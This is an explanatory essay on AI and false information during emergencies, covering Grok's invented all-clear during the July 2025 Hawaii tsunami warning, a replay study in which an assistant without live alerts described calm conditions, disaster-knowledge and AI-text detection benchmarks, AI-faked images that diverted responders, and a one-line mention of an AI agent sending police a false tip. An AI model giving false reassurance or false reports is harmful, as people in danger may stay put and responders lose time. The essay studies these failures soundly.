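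## Chatbots during the Pacific tsunami warning of July 2025

People who doubt a warning look for a second source, and by 2025 that source could be a chatbot. On 29 July 2025, while a tsunami warning covered all of Hawaii, Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, told users that the authorities had cancelled it. Telling people that there is no danger or no warning when there is one is false reassurance, which is usually more dangerous than a false alarm such as Hawaii's missile alert of 2018.

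### From the earthquake to the all-clear

The earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula at 1:25 p.m. Hawaii time. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center (2025), a US government office in Honolulu, first put its magnitude at 8.0, then raised it to 8.7 within the hour and finally to 8.8 that evening. In its first bulletin, the centre estimated that any wave would reach Hawaii at 7:17 p.m., nearly six hours after the earthquake. *29 July 2025 Kamchatka Tsunami* (McCreery, Weinstein and colleagues, 2025) combines the records of the centre, the state and the city of Honolulu, and is the source of most of the times below.

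| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1:33 p.m. | The centre issues a tsunami watch for Hawaii |
| 2:43 p.m. | The centre raises the watch to a warning |
| 2:47 p.m. | Honolulu orders people out of its standard evacuation zone |
| 3:22 p.m. | The state sends an alert to phones, television and radio |
| 3:23 p.m. | Grok's invented time for the cancellation; the centre issued nothing |
| 3:25 p.m. | The first sirens sound |
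| 3:51 p.m. | The centre's next bulletin keeps the warning in force |
| 4:17 p.m. | Evacuation orders are complete in every county |
| 7:23 p.m. | Observers see the first effects at Hanalei, on Kauai |
| 7:43 to 8:31 p.m. | The highest waves arrive, up to 1.7 metres |
| 10:38 p.m. | The centre lowers the warning to an advisory |
| 8:59 a.m. | The advisory ends |

The long wait left people plenty of time for milling, but official answers were sometimes hard to reach. Aloha State Daily's *Tsunami warning canceled* (2025), a page of running updates, reported at 3:30 p.m. that the state emergency agency's website appeared to be down, and at 4:28 that it was back. The outage came just after the phone alert and the first sirens had sent people looking for information.

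### What Grok and Google told people

Most of what is known about the chatbots comes from *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, an article in The Star syndicated from the San Francisco news site SFGATE. Grok wrote that the centre had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 p.m. "after data showed no significant waves" and that Hawaii was safe. Four minutes after making this claim, it correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska.

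The article does not give the time of either post. Both presumably appeared before 10:38 p.m., since the second was accurate about the warning. The exact time matters because someone on the shore who read the false post at 4 p.m. had three hours to find out it was wrong, while someone who read it at 7 p.m. had almost no time.

Grok replies automatically when a user tags it in a post, and other people can read the reply. A wrong answer can therefore mislead people who never asked the question, and it remains even if Grok answers correctly in another thread. Two neighbours who asked four minutes apart could have received opposite answers, each believing that they had checked.

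Users also complained that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google often places above its search results, gave inaccurate information about warnings in Hawaii and elsewhere. One critic called a summary "dangerously wrong" but had added "+ai" to the search to make a summary appear, so ordinary searchers may not have seen it. The Star does not report how many wrong answers came from either company or how many people read them.

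Google's spokesperson replied that Search updates quickly as new material appears and now showed a dedicated alert feature for the tsunami. When the reporter searched the next morning, Google showed a small advisory symbol and later, after the advisory for the San Francisco area had ended, only news stories. Such a feature is a sensible remedy because it displays the official status without relying on a model's summary. Grok answered one complaint with "We'll improve accuracy", but a chatbot's reply does not commit the company that runs it. X did not respond to SFGATE.

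### Invented waves and real ones

Fabricated videos spread at the same time. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, describes AI-made videos of giant waves flooding coastlines, some seemingly filmed from an aeroplane window, and reports that many drew millions of views. AAP FactCheck's *Tsunami images test truth after Russian earthquake* (2025) found dozens of fake or miscaptioned videos presented as footage from Japan, Hawaii and Russia.

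Some of the fake tsunami footage was recycled. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025) examined a compilation of ten clips with more than 12,000 likes on Instagram. Four of the clips had circulated earlier in July as footage of floods in Texas, so reusing them during the tsunami warning required only a new caption.

In the sample that Baig, Weber and colleagues (2025) examined in *Fact check* for the German broadcaster DW, falsehoods made without AI spread at least as widely as those made with it. An AI image of a submerged island in California, posted hours before any wave could have reached it, had about 95,000 views. A genuine video of people fleeing a rooftop pool, filmed in Bangkok in March, had 4.8 million. Posts accusing Oprah Winfrey of closing her private road on Maui to people fleeing uphill also reached millions, although the police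 had confirmed that the road was open. The road rumour, which involved no AI, was probably the most likely of these to affect an evacuation because it was about a route people might need.

View counts don't show where viewers were, so a video with five million views may have reached very few people in an evacuation zone. Beaty argues that such videos endanger lives but gives no evidence that they changed what anyone did that day.

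### How the evacuation went

Traffic was the main problem. The Associated Press' *People had hours before the tsunami hit Hawaii* describes how David Sun-Miyashiro got the alert on his phone in his 31st-floor flat in Honolulu. He was already far above any wave, but he drove off to fetch his father, who would need a lift to the airport later. After an hour he had covered only a few blocks, so he turned round, eventually abandoned the car and walked home with his small son. Other people left safe areas to buy petrol or shop at Costco, and many drove home from work to collect belongings or meet their families. The sense that there was plenty of time seems to have put more cars on the road.

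Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiʻi avoids a major tsunami strike after alerts send people away* (2025) described traffic at a standstill even far from the sea. In Straight Arrow News' *Officials, experts grapple with how to improve tsunami warning issues in July*, a Red Cross volunteer said that a trip that usually takes 15 minutes had taken her two and a half hours, and that she then found the shelter full.

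A year later, Honolulu published its review of the response. According to Civil Beat (2026), the review cited early findings from a state traffic study that 92 per cent of vehicle traffic on Oahu was unnecessary. The city's maps show a narrow evacuation zone for ordinary tsunamis and a wider one for extreme tsunamis. Only the narrow zone applied, but many residents did not know this, so many people outside it evacuated too, an effect known as an evacuation shadow. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *New report lays out highs and lows of Honolulu tsunami response* (2026) also connects the unnecessary trips with confusion about who was at risk.

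Officials contributed to the confusion. Honolulu's helpful 2:47 p.m. message included a link to the map, guidance on moving to a higher floor, and a request that people outside the zone stay off the roads. McCreery and colleagues acknowledge in their slides that the statewide alerts then reduced the reach of this local guidance. State alerts and press briefings also interrupted the mayor's briefings.

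Businger, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaii, argues that the state should not have evacuated the south-facing shores, where he reports no discernible tsunami waves (Businger, 2025). The warning centre's bulletins give some support to the broader evacuation, because the centre warned in them that waves wrap around islands and that all shores were at risk. A gauge in Honolulu, on the south side of Oahu, later recorded about a foot. That height is harmless, but at 3 p.m. nobody could be sure the waves would be that small.

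The evacuation succeeded despite the traffic. Congestion in the main evacuation zone had largely cleared by the time the first wave was due, and nobody died. A photographer from Arizona, who took about 90 minutes to drive partway across the island, told the Associated Press that he hadn't heard a single car horn.

### Whether anyone acted on a wrong answer

No one is known to have stayed in danger, or gone back into it, because of an answer from Grok or Google, and no such person appears in the press accounts. The Honolulu Department of Emergency Management's *Tsunami Warning* (2025), a briefing in which the police, fire, ambulance and transport services listed what had gone wrong, does not mention chatbots or online rumours among its lessons.

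This is weak evidence that the answers did no harm. The city's review counted cars, so it would have missed anyone who believed Grok and stayed home. The waves were also low enough that most people wrongly reassured in the evacuation zone would have been unharmed and had little reason to tell a reporter. With a larger tsunami, the same answers might have led to casualties that could be investigated.

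The visible mistake that day was that too many people left, which false reassurance cannot explain. Fake wave videos could in principle have contributed by making the threat look more immediate. But people gave reasons for driving such as family, fuel, shopping and uncertainty about the evacuation zones, and these are enough to explain the traffic jam without any AI.

Accurate social media posts changed at least one person's plans for the better. Civil Beat reports that Quentin Rita, who had flown back to Oahu to reach his four-year-old son, saw posts about the gridlock when he landed. He left his car at the airport, jogged four miles to a railway station with about 30 pounds of luggage and caught the last train with a minute to spare. People who ignore social media altogether because of fakes miss this kind of help.

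### How a confident wrong answer comes about

A language model learns from text collected up to some date, so it has no information about an earthquake that happened this afternoon unless other software retrieves reports of it and adds them to the model's input. An assistant without such software can still write a fluent description of conditions in Honolulu based on what the city is usually like. The description will be roughly right on most days, so users have no reason to suspect it on a day when it is wrong.

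Grok probably failed in a different way. Its post named the right agency and referred to a warning issued that day, so it seems to have had current material but got it wrong. Software that searches posts and web pages can return text that is old, about another coast, or popular but false. The model then turns whatever it receives into one confident statement, without the dates and doubts that a reader might have noticed in the originals.

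Tsunami information is unusually easy to mishandle in this way. Aloha State Daily kept adding to the same page, so a headline about the cancellation now sits above entries written while the warning was in force. The warning centre's 3:51 p.m. bulletin listed a deep-ocean reading of only 0.9 feet, with a note that waves at the coast are generally much larger. A summary that included the reading but omitted the note would closely resemble Grok's claim that data showed no significant waves. There is no evidence that Grok's error arose from this bulletin, but the example shows how an incomplete summary of a genuine official source can give a false all-clear.

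Even the official information about the end of the warning was inconsistent. In the city's briefing, the fire department records an "All Clear" from the emergency operations centre by 9:30 p.m., more than an hour before the tsunami centre lowered its warning. Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *11:15 P.M., July 29, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Warning downgraded* (2025) needed a correction ten minutes later to make clear that evacuations were no longer required. An assistant usually has to pick one version and answer, whereas a person can telephone to sort out such contradictions.

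Lindell and Perry's model of household decisions begins with whether the threat is real. People who can't tell keep looking for information, but a clear "no" ends the search, even if it is wrong. AARP's *Your Guide to the New Google Search Results* cites a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which people shown an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a link in the results, and a quarter ended their browsing session after reaching the summary. Pew studied ordinary searches, and people who fear for their lives may well be more persistent. If the same habit carries over to emergencies, AI summaries shorten milling, the search for confirmation before acting. That saves valuable minutes when the summary is right, but people lose the chance to discover any error in it.

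An analysis by the start-up Oumi for the New York Times found the summaries accurate about 90 per cent of the time, according to *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). Popular Science's *Study* attributes some of the errors to the summaries' use of Facebook and Reddit posts as sources. The 90 per cent figure is an average over all kinds of searches, and accuracy is probably lower in the first hour of an emergency, because official facts are scarce and speculation is plentiful. Even 90 per cent would be too low by the earlier arithmetic for forged all-clears.

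### A replay of real alerts

Fadurudeen tried to measure false reassurance after noticing a case of it in Tucson, Arizona. During a flash flood warning, a version of his preparedness assistant that was given only the season and current conditions said there were no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

Because the service's feed carries only current alerts and recent history, he wrote a program to record alerts as they appeared, along with the weather at each place. From four days of recordings in October 2026, he built 117 replayable cases. An official alert was in force in 69 of them. Another 32 were controls from American locations with no alert, and 16 were from places outside the United States that the service does not cover. He tested the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on each case under several arrangements. These varied in whether they included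 the real alerts and whether they used the product's own instructions or neutral wording.

| What the model received | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Alarm rated moderate or higher on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts and the product's own instructions | 0 of 66 (0%) | 0 of 32 (0%) | 0 of 32 (0%) |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 (0%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 (3.1%) |
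| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 (96.9%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |
| No alerts, and an instruction to disclose this | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 (100%) | 15 of 32 (46.9%) |

In these cases, the model gave no false reassurance when it had access to the alerts. Without them, it gave false reassurance in more than a third of its answers. It described conditions as calm or unremarkable, or wrote that there was no immediate threat. Unlike the Tucson version and Grok, it never flatly denied that an alert existed. Its answers were milder than "Hawaii is safe", but perhaps harder to catch, because they contained no specific claim that a user could check.

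The figure of 37.7 per cent also understates how often the blind model was unhelpful. In another 19 answers it addressed the wrong hazard, and in 7 it played down the danger without denying it. Only 17 of the 69 answers dealt correctly with the hazard in the alert.

The third result is the most surprising, because a seemingly obvious and easy remedy showed no sign of helping. When Fadurudeen told the blind model to say that it couldn't see live alerts and to refer people to official sources, the rate of false reassurance rose slightly, to 44.9 per cent. The increase could easily be chance, because the two blind versions differed in 23 cases, 14 in one direction and 9 in the other. Twelve answers disclosed the gap, but 31 described a calm day anyway, so an assistant told to be open about what it doesn't know can evidently still fill in the missing facts.

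Even with alert data, the model under neutral instructions reported some level of concern in 28 of the 32 quiet-day controls (87.5 per cent), though it rated 27 of these only "minor". Whether that matters depends on how people react to repeated low-level alarm, and the tornado studies disagree about the effects of false alarms. Adding one sentence to the neutral instructions, which told the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, cut the alarm rate to 31.3 per cent. Removing the same sentence from the product's full instructions hardly changed the results, so other parts of those instructions must have had a similar effect.

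The study has serious limits, most of which Fadurudeen sets out himself. He tested one model in one product, which he had built, and he alone judged the answers. On his first reading, he marked 6 of the 66 answers from the full product (9.1 per cent) as false reassurance. He then wrote a more detailed set of categories, and the count fell to zero. The new categories are defensible, since the six answers had named the hazard, but he wrote them after seeing the result. The gap between 0 and 37.7 per cent is wide enough that it would remain if some labels were changed. The zero is less certain, and even on his count the true rate could be as high as 5.5 per cent.

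There were also no alerts of the highest severity, "Extreme", almost none for tornadoes, hurricanes or wildfires, and none for tsunamis once he had removed the test warnings. The recording computer was asleep for 77 per cent of the four days, so it probably missed many short warnings, which leave people the least time to check. The full product gave no answer in three of the alert cases, apparently because they were complicated enough to exceed its length limit, so a user in one of those places would have received nothing.

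The replay also differs from what happened in Hawaii. It mainly tests a model that lacks current information, whereas Grok seems to have had current information and misused it. An assistant that reads official alerts directly should largely avoid both problems, if it follows the alert when a popular post contradicts it. Fadurudeen did not test such a conflict.

### Why exam scores look so much better

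AI models do very well on tests of disaster knowledge. In *DisastQA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) assembled 3,000 questions about eight kinds of disaster, from floods to disease outbreaks, and tested 20 models on them. On the 2,000 multiple-choice questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 93.1 per cent without any documents to consult. It scored 99.7 per cent when given the correct passage, and 96.7 per cent when that passage was mixed with four distracting ones.

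They conclude that performance falls sharply under realistic noise. This seems overstated for the strongest models, since GPT-5.2 lost three points and still did better than with no documents. The conclusion fits some of the weaker models better. On the open-ended questions, Google's small Gemma-7B model covered 72.9 per cent of the key facts without documents but only 69.7 per cent with the mixed documents.

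These scores are compatible with Fadurudeen's results because they measure different abilities. Chen and colleagues drew their questions from existing disaster reports, and the answers do not change. Hawaii's tsunami alert status, by contrast, changed four times in less than 20 hours, from no alert to a watch, a warning, an advisory and back to no alert. A model could answer every textbook question about tsunamis correctly and still have no information about which alert, if any, is in effect.

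The noisy version of the test always includes the correct passage, so a model can succeed by finding it. In an emergency, that passage may not exist yet or the search software may have missed it. The assistant should then say it does not know, but the multiple-choice format gives no credit for that answer. A test closer to what went wrong in Hawaii would give a model the 2:43 p.m. warning, a popular post claiming a cancellation and a news page about an earlier tsunami, then ask at 4 p.m. whether it is safe to go home. A second version would leave out the warning. Stronger models will presumably do better on the first version, but in the second, better reasoning cannot recover an alert the model never received.

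### How many people ask

How much AI assistants affect an evacuation depends on how many people consult them and what they do with the answers. Google's chief executive said in July 2025 that AI Overviews had passed two billion monthly users. Many of them had typed a search and been shown a summary without choosing to ask an AI. The figure covers searches of every kind, so it indicates how many people an error could reach, not how many consult AI during a disaster.

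A rough calculation shows which quantities matter. The number of people who stay in danger because of an assistant is

N × a × f × s

where N is the number of people in the danger zone, a the share who ask an assistant, f the share of those who receive false reassurance, and s the share of those who then stop checking and stay. Suppose 10,000 people are in the zone, 5 per cent ask, 38 per cent of the answers are falsely reassuring, and one in ten of the people who receive such an answer relies on it. That gives 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.38 × 0.1, or 19 people. If half the population asks, it is 190. Only the 38 per cent comes from a measurement, and from one with a blind model and no tsunamis.

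The formula leaves out the people an assistant could help, and there were many in Honolulu. Most drivers on the road that afternoon did not need to be there and did not know whether their own address was at risk. The city has since launched the Oahu Hazard Explorer, a tool that explains which hazards threaten a given address. An assistant that combined such a map with the live warning could have told Sun-Miyashiro to stay on the 31st floor. It would need more information than the system in Fadurudeen's replay, which received each alert's headline and a few other fields but not the official instructions. The benefit would be greater in a tsunami that begins near Hawaii. The deputy director of Honolulu's emergency department told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that residents would then have less than 30 minutes.

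## The fake photograph that stopped trains in Lancaster

Emergency services and the companies that run bridges and railways also often have to act on reports before they can confirm them. On the night of 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire and the southern Lake District in north-west England. A picture that seemed to show severe damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster, then spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and immediately stopped all trains over the bridge, according to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025).

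Engineers inspected the bridge and found it intact. The closure lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*. Network Rail complained that such hoaxes delayed passengers at the taxpayer's expense and added to its front-line teams' workload.

The picture was probably made with AI, but nobody has shown how it was made. Two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's origin was still unverified and nobody had opened a formal investigation. A skilled person could have made a similar picture years ago with ordinary editing software. With generative AI, almost anyone can make a convincing picture of a particular local bridge within hours of an earthquake, while people are still wondering what it damaged.

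### Whether Network Rail was fooled

Misbar describes Network Rail as "falling for a hoax". Lord Hendy, a transport minister, gave a different account in a written answer to Parliament, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). He wrote that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. Staff respond to such reports by slowing or stopping the trains and sending someone to look. Meanwhile, they check the report against information from train drivers, cameras and structural sensors.

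If this is right, Network Rail staff could have decided to stop trains without believing the picture, as long as they thought it might be real. Suppose, for illustration, that closing the bridge does 1 unit of harm and letting a train onto a broken bridge does 10,000. Closing it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of real damage is above 1 in 10,000. Even if 99 out of 100 such pictures were fake, the chance would be 1 in 100, a hundred times the threshold. A small earthquake had also just happened, which made real damage a little more plausible.

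It made sense to stop the trains first and check the photograph afterwards, as it does to act on a doubtful missile alert before confirming it. Although the closure disrupted trains, it looks more like a safety system working than a failure.

However, the minister was defending the railway, and he doesn't explain why the cameras and sensors he lists as tools for checking reports didn't settle the matter sooner. Cameras may have shown very little in the middle of a December night. If a camera or a passing driver could have confirmed in ten minutes that the bridge was safe, most of the delay was avoidable, even though stopping the trains was right.

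### A wolf in an official alert

Officials in Daejeon, South Korea, passed on a fake photograph as real. On 8 April 2026, a two-year-old wolf called Neukgu dug his way out of the city's zoo. Hours later, a picture of a wolf trotting through a nearby intersection was circulating. Police allege that a 40-year-old man used ChatGPT to add the wolf to a photograph of the street and posted the result in a company group chat, according to the AI Incident Database's *Purportedly AI-Generated Image Reportedly Misled Daejeon Authorities Searching for Escaped Wolf Neukgu*. He told police he had done it for fun. The authorities did not specify whether he had sent them the picture himself, according to Koh and Kwon's *South Korea police arrest man for posting AI photo of runaway wolf*.

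The picture reached officials at the search's situation room. According to The Independent's *Search for escaped wolf in South Korea enters fourth day* (2026), the fire department consulted zoo staff, then shared the picture with the media and the city government, which sent a public safety alert. Asia Business Daily's *"I Did It for Fun"... Man in His 40s Arrested* adds that officials used the picture in briefings and that search teams moved from the hills near the zoo to the district it showed. A source in the fire department later said the situation had been too urgent to verify further.

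So many parents hurried to collect their children from a nearby primary school that they overwhelmed the staff and contributed to the school's closure the next day. The city had just reported a wolf in the neighbourhood, so fetching a child was a fairly reasonable response to a bad warning, although The Independent calls it panic.

A resident who doubted the picture and checked with the authorities would have found the alert and the press briefing, both based on it, and wrongly become more confident that the picture was real.

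It is less clear how much the picture delayed the search. Police put the delay at up to nine days, according to The Star's *South Korea arrests man for spreading AI-generated image of escaped wolf* (2026). That seems too high, since the wolf was free for only nine days in total. A thermal camera picked him up in the hills near the zoo at about 1:30 on the morning after the escape, so searchers had a reliable sighting within a day. Rain also forced them to pull back their drones. The Independent cites experts with a more plausible estimate, who thought the confusion might have lost searchers part of the first 48 hours, when the wolf's instinct to return home was strongest.

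The picture was one of many bad reports. By the fourth day, police and fire authorities had received more than 100 sightings that turned out to be mistaken or based on doctored or AI-generated images. It is not known how many involved AI. One sighting, about 23 kilometres away, led to an hour-long search that found nothing. The fire authorities then said they would send teams only after vets and other experts had confirmed a report. This saves searchers' time but delays the response to real sightings, and the wolf can move on in the meantime.

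Engineers in Lancaster had an easier task than the people searching for the wolf. A bridge stays in place, so one inspection settled whether it was damaged. Searchers who find an empty intersection learn only that the wolf is not there now, so a fake sighting can keep misleading them even after they check it.

### Crocodiles, a missing boy and another bridge

Fakes don't need a large audience to divert responders. On 20 August 2026, Ye Lin, a man in Singapore, sent one person an AI-generated picture of a crocodile at Pandan Reservoir, according to the charges (Tan, 2026, *Man charged over fake image of crocodile at Pandan Reservoir*). He worked for the contractor that maintained the reservoir, and his supervisor reported the picture (CNA, 2026, *PUB says AI detection tools gave 'inconclusive' results on Pandan Reservoir crocodile*). PUB, the national water agency, stopped rowing and canoeing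 while it looked for the animal (TechRadar, *Singapore man faces 10 years in jail for AI crocodile picture*). Millions of people watched fake wave videos during the Pacific tsunami warning, but the videos had no known effect on the evacuation. PUB acted on the crocodile picture because it reached someone whose report the agency had good reason to take seriously.

The agency ran AI detection tools on the picture, but the results were inconclusive. When a member of parliament asked how the government would verify what the public sends in, the minister for home affairs replied that police may forensically examine images submitted to mislead them. In his reply, published in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Verifying AI deepfake images in public reports following fake crocodile sighting* (2026), he mostly asked people not to submit fakes. A forensic examination may help to convict someone later,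 but an agency deciding whether to clear the water needs an answer immediately.

Ye Lin went to jail in December, according to CNA's *Man jailed after using AI to generate image of crocodile* (2026). He told the court he had made the picture for his own amusement and had not known it would cause so much trouble. The suspect in Daejeon gave a similar explanation. Prison may deter people who want to deceive the authorities, but it is less likely to deter someone who never imagines that the authorities will see their joke.

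Punishment can also discourage honest reports. In Vietnam, a woman reported a crocodile after believing an AI picture that her daughter had made as a prank. Local authorities warned residents and searched for the animal until the daughter confessed. They then fined the mother the equivalent of about 440,000 South Korean won for spreading false information, according to Seoul Shinmun's *딸 보낸 ‘80㎏ 악어 사진’에 화들짝…신고한 엄마에 44만원 ‘벌금’, 왜* (2026). Anyone who hears of that fine has a reason not to report a crocodile, even a real one. The Singaporean minister's warning was narrower, covering people who circulate falsehoods knowingly or give the authorities false information or fabricated evidence.

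The evidence from North America is thinner. In July 2026, on the fifth day of a search for an 11-year-old boy with autism who could not speak, Calgary police said online misinformation was taking resources away from the search, according to the Winnipeg Free Press (2026). People had shared AI-altered images and videos that supposedly showed the boy or gave information about where he was, and one false report said he was dead. Police continued to search as though he were alive. They are the best judges of their own workload, but without a count of the officers or hours diverted, nobody can tell how much the fakes slowed them down.

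*Fake AI image of Wyoming bridge collapsing sparks real concerns* (Dunmire, 2026) reports that a fabricated picture of a bridge collapse near Wyoming, Michigan, raised questions in November 2026 about how such fakes could strain local police. This case is the closest match to Lancaster in subject, but it shows only that people worried responders could be diverted.

### Why responders need reports from the public

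If responders ignored unconfirmed reports, they would avoid all of this but miss many true reports. In a flood or an earthquake, residents often know what has happened on their street long before an official arrives. During Hurricane Harvey, which flooded parts of Texas in 2017, people posted rescue requests with their addresses on social media. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, messages from the public helped search and rescue teams find out what people needed and where.

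*CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) describes software that now does part of this work. One program, VictimFinder, picks out posts that ask for rescue so that other software can extract the addresses and map them. It scored 0.919 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of rescue requests it finds with the share of the posts it picks that are rescue requests. But VictimFinder does not test whether a request is true, so an invented post about a family trapped at a plausible address would look just like the posts it is supposed to find.

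Such a post could send a boat to an empty house. Many of them, each with a different address, could create a false cluster of need on the map and draw boats and medical teams away from people who are actually trapped. Zhou and Zhan present this as a hypothetical scenario. AI agents could also send false reports, and one has already sent a false tip to police in Philadelphia.

### Whether software can spot AI-written posts

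An obvious defence is to filter out AI-written posts before anyone acts on them. The CrisisFake benchmark tests whether existing detectors can do this. To build it, Zhou and Zhan took 3,000 posts that people wrote during nine disasters between 2012 and 2017, before tools like ChatGPT existed, and made three further versions of each, for a total of 12,000 texts.

| Version | How it was made | The earthquake post |
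|---|---|---|
| Human | A person wrote it during the disaster | The number of victims "has grown up to 319" |
| Proofread | An AI model corrected only spelling, grammar and punctuation | "has grown to 319" |
| AI-written | A model wrote a new post from a list of the facts | "At least 319 people were killed" |
| AI-written with emotion | A model added fear, sadness, anger or hope | "A worrying development" comes first |

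The first two versions count as human-written and the last two as AI-written, so a detector should give a post similar scores before and after proofreading, and give both AI-written versions higher scores.

The detectors did about as well as guessing. Zhou and Zhan measured them by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI post a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The fourteen combinations of detection method and language model they tried ranged from 0.402 to 0.517. Even OSM-Det, a detector built for social media, reached only 0.521.

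A stricter threshold can reduce the number of human posts a detector flags, but it can't make the detector better at distinguishing them from AI posts. With thresholds meant to flag no more than 5 per cent of human posts, the best of the fourteen detectors caught 3.6 per cent of the AI posts and flagged 5.5 per cent of the human ones, so it caught fewer AI posts than flagging 5.5 per cent of all posts at random would have.

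To see what these rates would mean in use, suppose that a control room receives 1,000 posts and that AI wrote 100 of them.

| Detector | AI posts flagged, of 100 | Human posts flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det at its normal setting | 39 | 340 |
| Best of the fourteen at the strict setting | 4 | 50 |
| OSM-Det retrained on disaster posts, strict setting | 28 | 15 |

The retrained version looks much better, with an AUROC of 0.817, but much of the improvement came from flaws in the benchmark. When Zhou and Zhan cleaned the AI posts, they accidentally left "RT", the old mark for a retweet, in 10.8 per cent of them, while no human posts contained it. A simple program using only seven surface features, such as hashtags and length, separated the original human posts from the plain AI ones better than the retrained detector did (0.784 against 0.733). After they removed most of these clues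 and retrained the detector, its score on that comparison fell to 0.594. A control room should probably expect fewer than the 28 catches it made in the test.

#### True reports that AI has polished

A trapped person who writes poor English might ask a chatbot to correct a plea for help before posting it. A detector that mistook the corrected plea for a fake could hide a real emergency. CrisisFake is somewhat reassuring because it found that proofreading barely changed the scores. The retrained detector could not distinguish proofread posts from the originals (0.504).

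This is only limited reassurance, though, because the proofreading was so light that it left more than half the posts unchanged. A chatbot that translates a plea from Spanish or writes one from a few scribbled facts does much more, and the result would closely resemble the posts that CrisisFake labels as AI. A better detector would be more likely to reject it. The problem is the goal of detecting AI text, as it was with AI labels on official warnings, because authorship is at best a weak clue to whether someone is trapped.

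CrisisFake can't test that because it contains no false reports. Zhou and Zhan built the AI posts from the facts in the human ones, so a perfect score would show only that a detector could recognise AI writing. They accept that identifying who or what wrote a post doesn't establish whether it is true, and recommend relying on corroborated claims, accountable sources and evidence from outside the text, including provenance records where they exist.

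The benchmark has other limits. All the AI posts came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model that Zhou and Zhan had trained to imitate disaster posts, although they used a newer model to repair some of the bad ones. The posts average around 15 words, so detectors have little text to analyze. Current models write more naturally, so their posts are probably no easier to detect. The results also don't apply to pictures like the one in Lancaster. For those, the inconclusive tools in Singapore are only one example.

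### How false reports fill a queue

If software can't reliably remove false reports, people have to check them, and each check causes more delay when those people are already busy. Suppose one crew inspects every report of damage in a region, working around the clock and averaging 90 minutes per check, about as long as the Lancaster closure. It can make 16 checks a day. Reports arrive irregularly, so some have to wait even when the crew has time to spare overall.

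The standard single-server model from queueing theory gives the average wait. It assumes that reports arrive at random, that the length of a check also varies at random, and that the crew takes reports in order. The average wait before a check begins is

W = T × λ ÷ (μ − λ)

where T is the average length of a check, λ the number of reports a day and μ the number the crew can check in a day. With 8 reports a day, the wait is 1.5 × 8 ÷ (16 − 8), or 1.5 hours. With 14, it is 1.5 × 14 ÷ (16 − 14), or 10.5 hours. The number of reports has risen by three-quarters, and the wait is seven times as long.

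The effect is worse if the operator, like Network Rail, closes each site as soon as a report comes in and keeps it closed until the crew has finished.

| Reports a day | Average wait | Average closure | Sites closed at any one time, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 0.3 |
| 8 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours | 1 |
| 12 | 4.5 hours | 6 hours | 3 |
| 14 | 10.5 hours | 12 hours | 7 |
| 15 | 22.5 hours | 24 hours | 15 |

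At 16 or more reports a day, the queue keeps growing. The harm rises sharply near that point because the crew has almost no spare time to catch up after a busy spell.

If 8 honest reports a day is normal, six fakes a day are enough to move the region from the second row to the fourth. One person with an image generator could easily make that many. Closing the bridge in Lancaster was sensible because there was only one such report that night. At 14 reports a day, the same policy would keep seven sites closed at a time, and managers would come under pressure to reopen some without checking them. The people harmed would include hospital patients who need an ambulance to cross one of those bridges, whether or not they had ever seen a fake.

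The model is a simplification. If every check took exactly 90 minutes, the waits would be half as long. The averages also describe a steady flow over many days, while an earthquake may bring a burst of reports in one night. A sensible control room would deal with the most dangerous reports first. Many people may also report the same picture, and the Lancaster picture required only one inspection however many people shared it, but 50 invented rescue requests with different addresses could each require their own.

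By the same arithmetic, a second crew would cut the average wait from 10.5 hours to about 21 minutes when there are 14 reports a day. If staff could settle half the reports by checking cameras and sensors or asking train drivers before sending a crew, the average wait for the rest would fall to about 1 hour and 10 minutes. These remote checks would save little time on a quiet night.

A poor detector could also shorten the wait. If OSM-Det at its normal setting screened the 8 honest reports and 6 fakes, and flagged them at the same rates as in CrisisFake, the average wait would fall to about 1.8 hours. But it would discard about three honest reports a day and let nearly four fakes through. Discarding reports at random would shorten the queue almost as well, and a manager who looked only at waiting times might not notice the difference.

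## Rumours about the attackers in Southport and at Bondi Beach

False reports can also bring people together against the wrong target. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old British citizen killed three girls and injured ten other people at a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England, according to *Fuelling hate*, a campaign report introduced by Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Within hours, people online were falsely calling the attacker a Muslim asylum seeker and had given him a false name. Over the following days, crowds rioted in towns across the country, and many of them attacked mosques and migrants.

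This was alarmingly effective coordination, better than many evacuations achieve. Strangers heard the same message, believed others would act on it, and arrived at the same places at the same time.

### What the police could say

The police could not publish the suspect's identity because he was under 18. They also could not reveal his previous conviction, or that officials had referred him to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme, because such publicity can prejudice a trial. *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), an inquiry report by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, adds that police and prosecutors discussed disclosing his religious background because Muslims were facing hate crimes, but decided against it.

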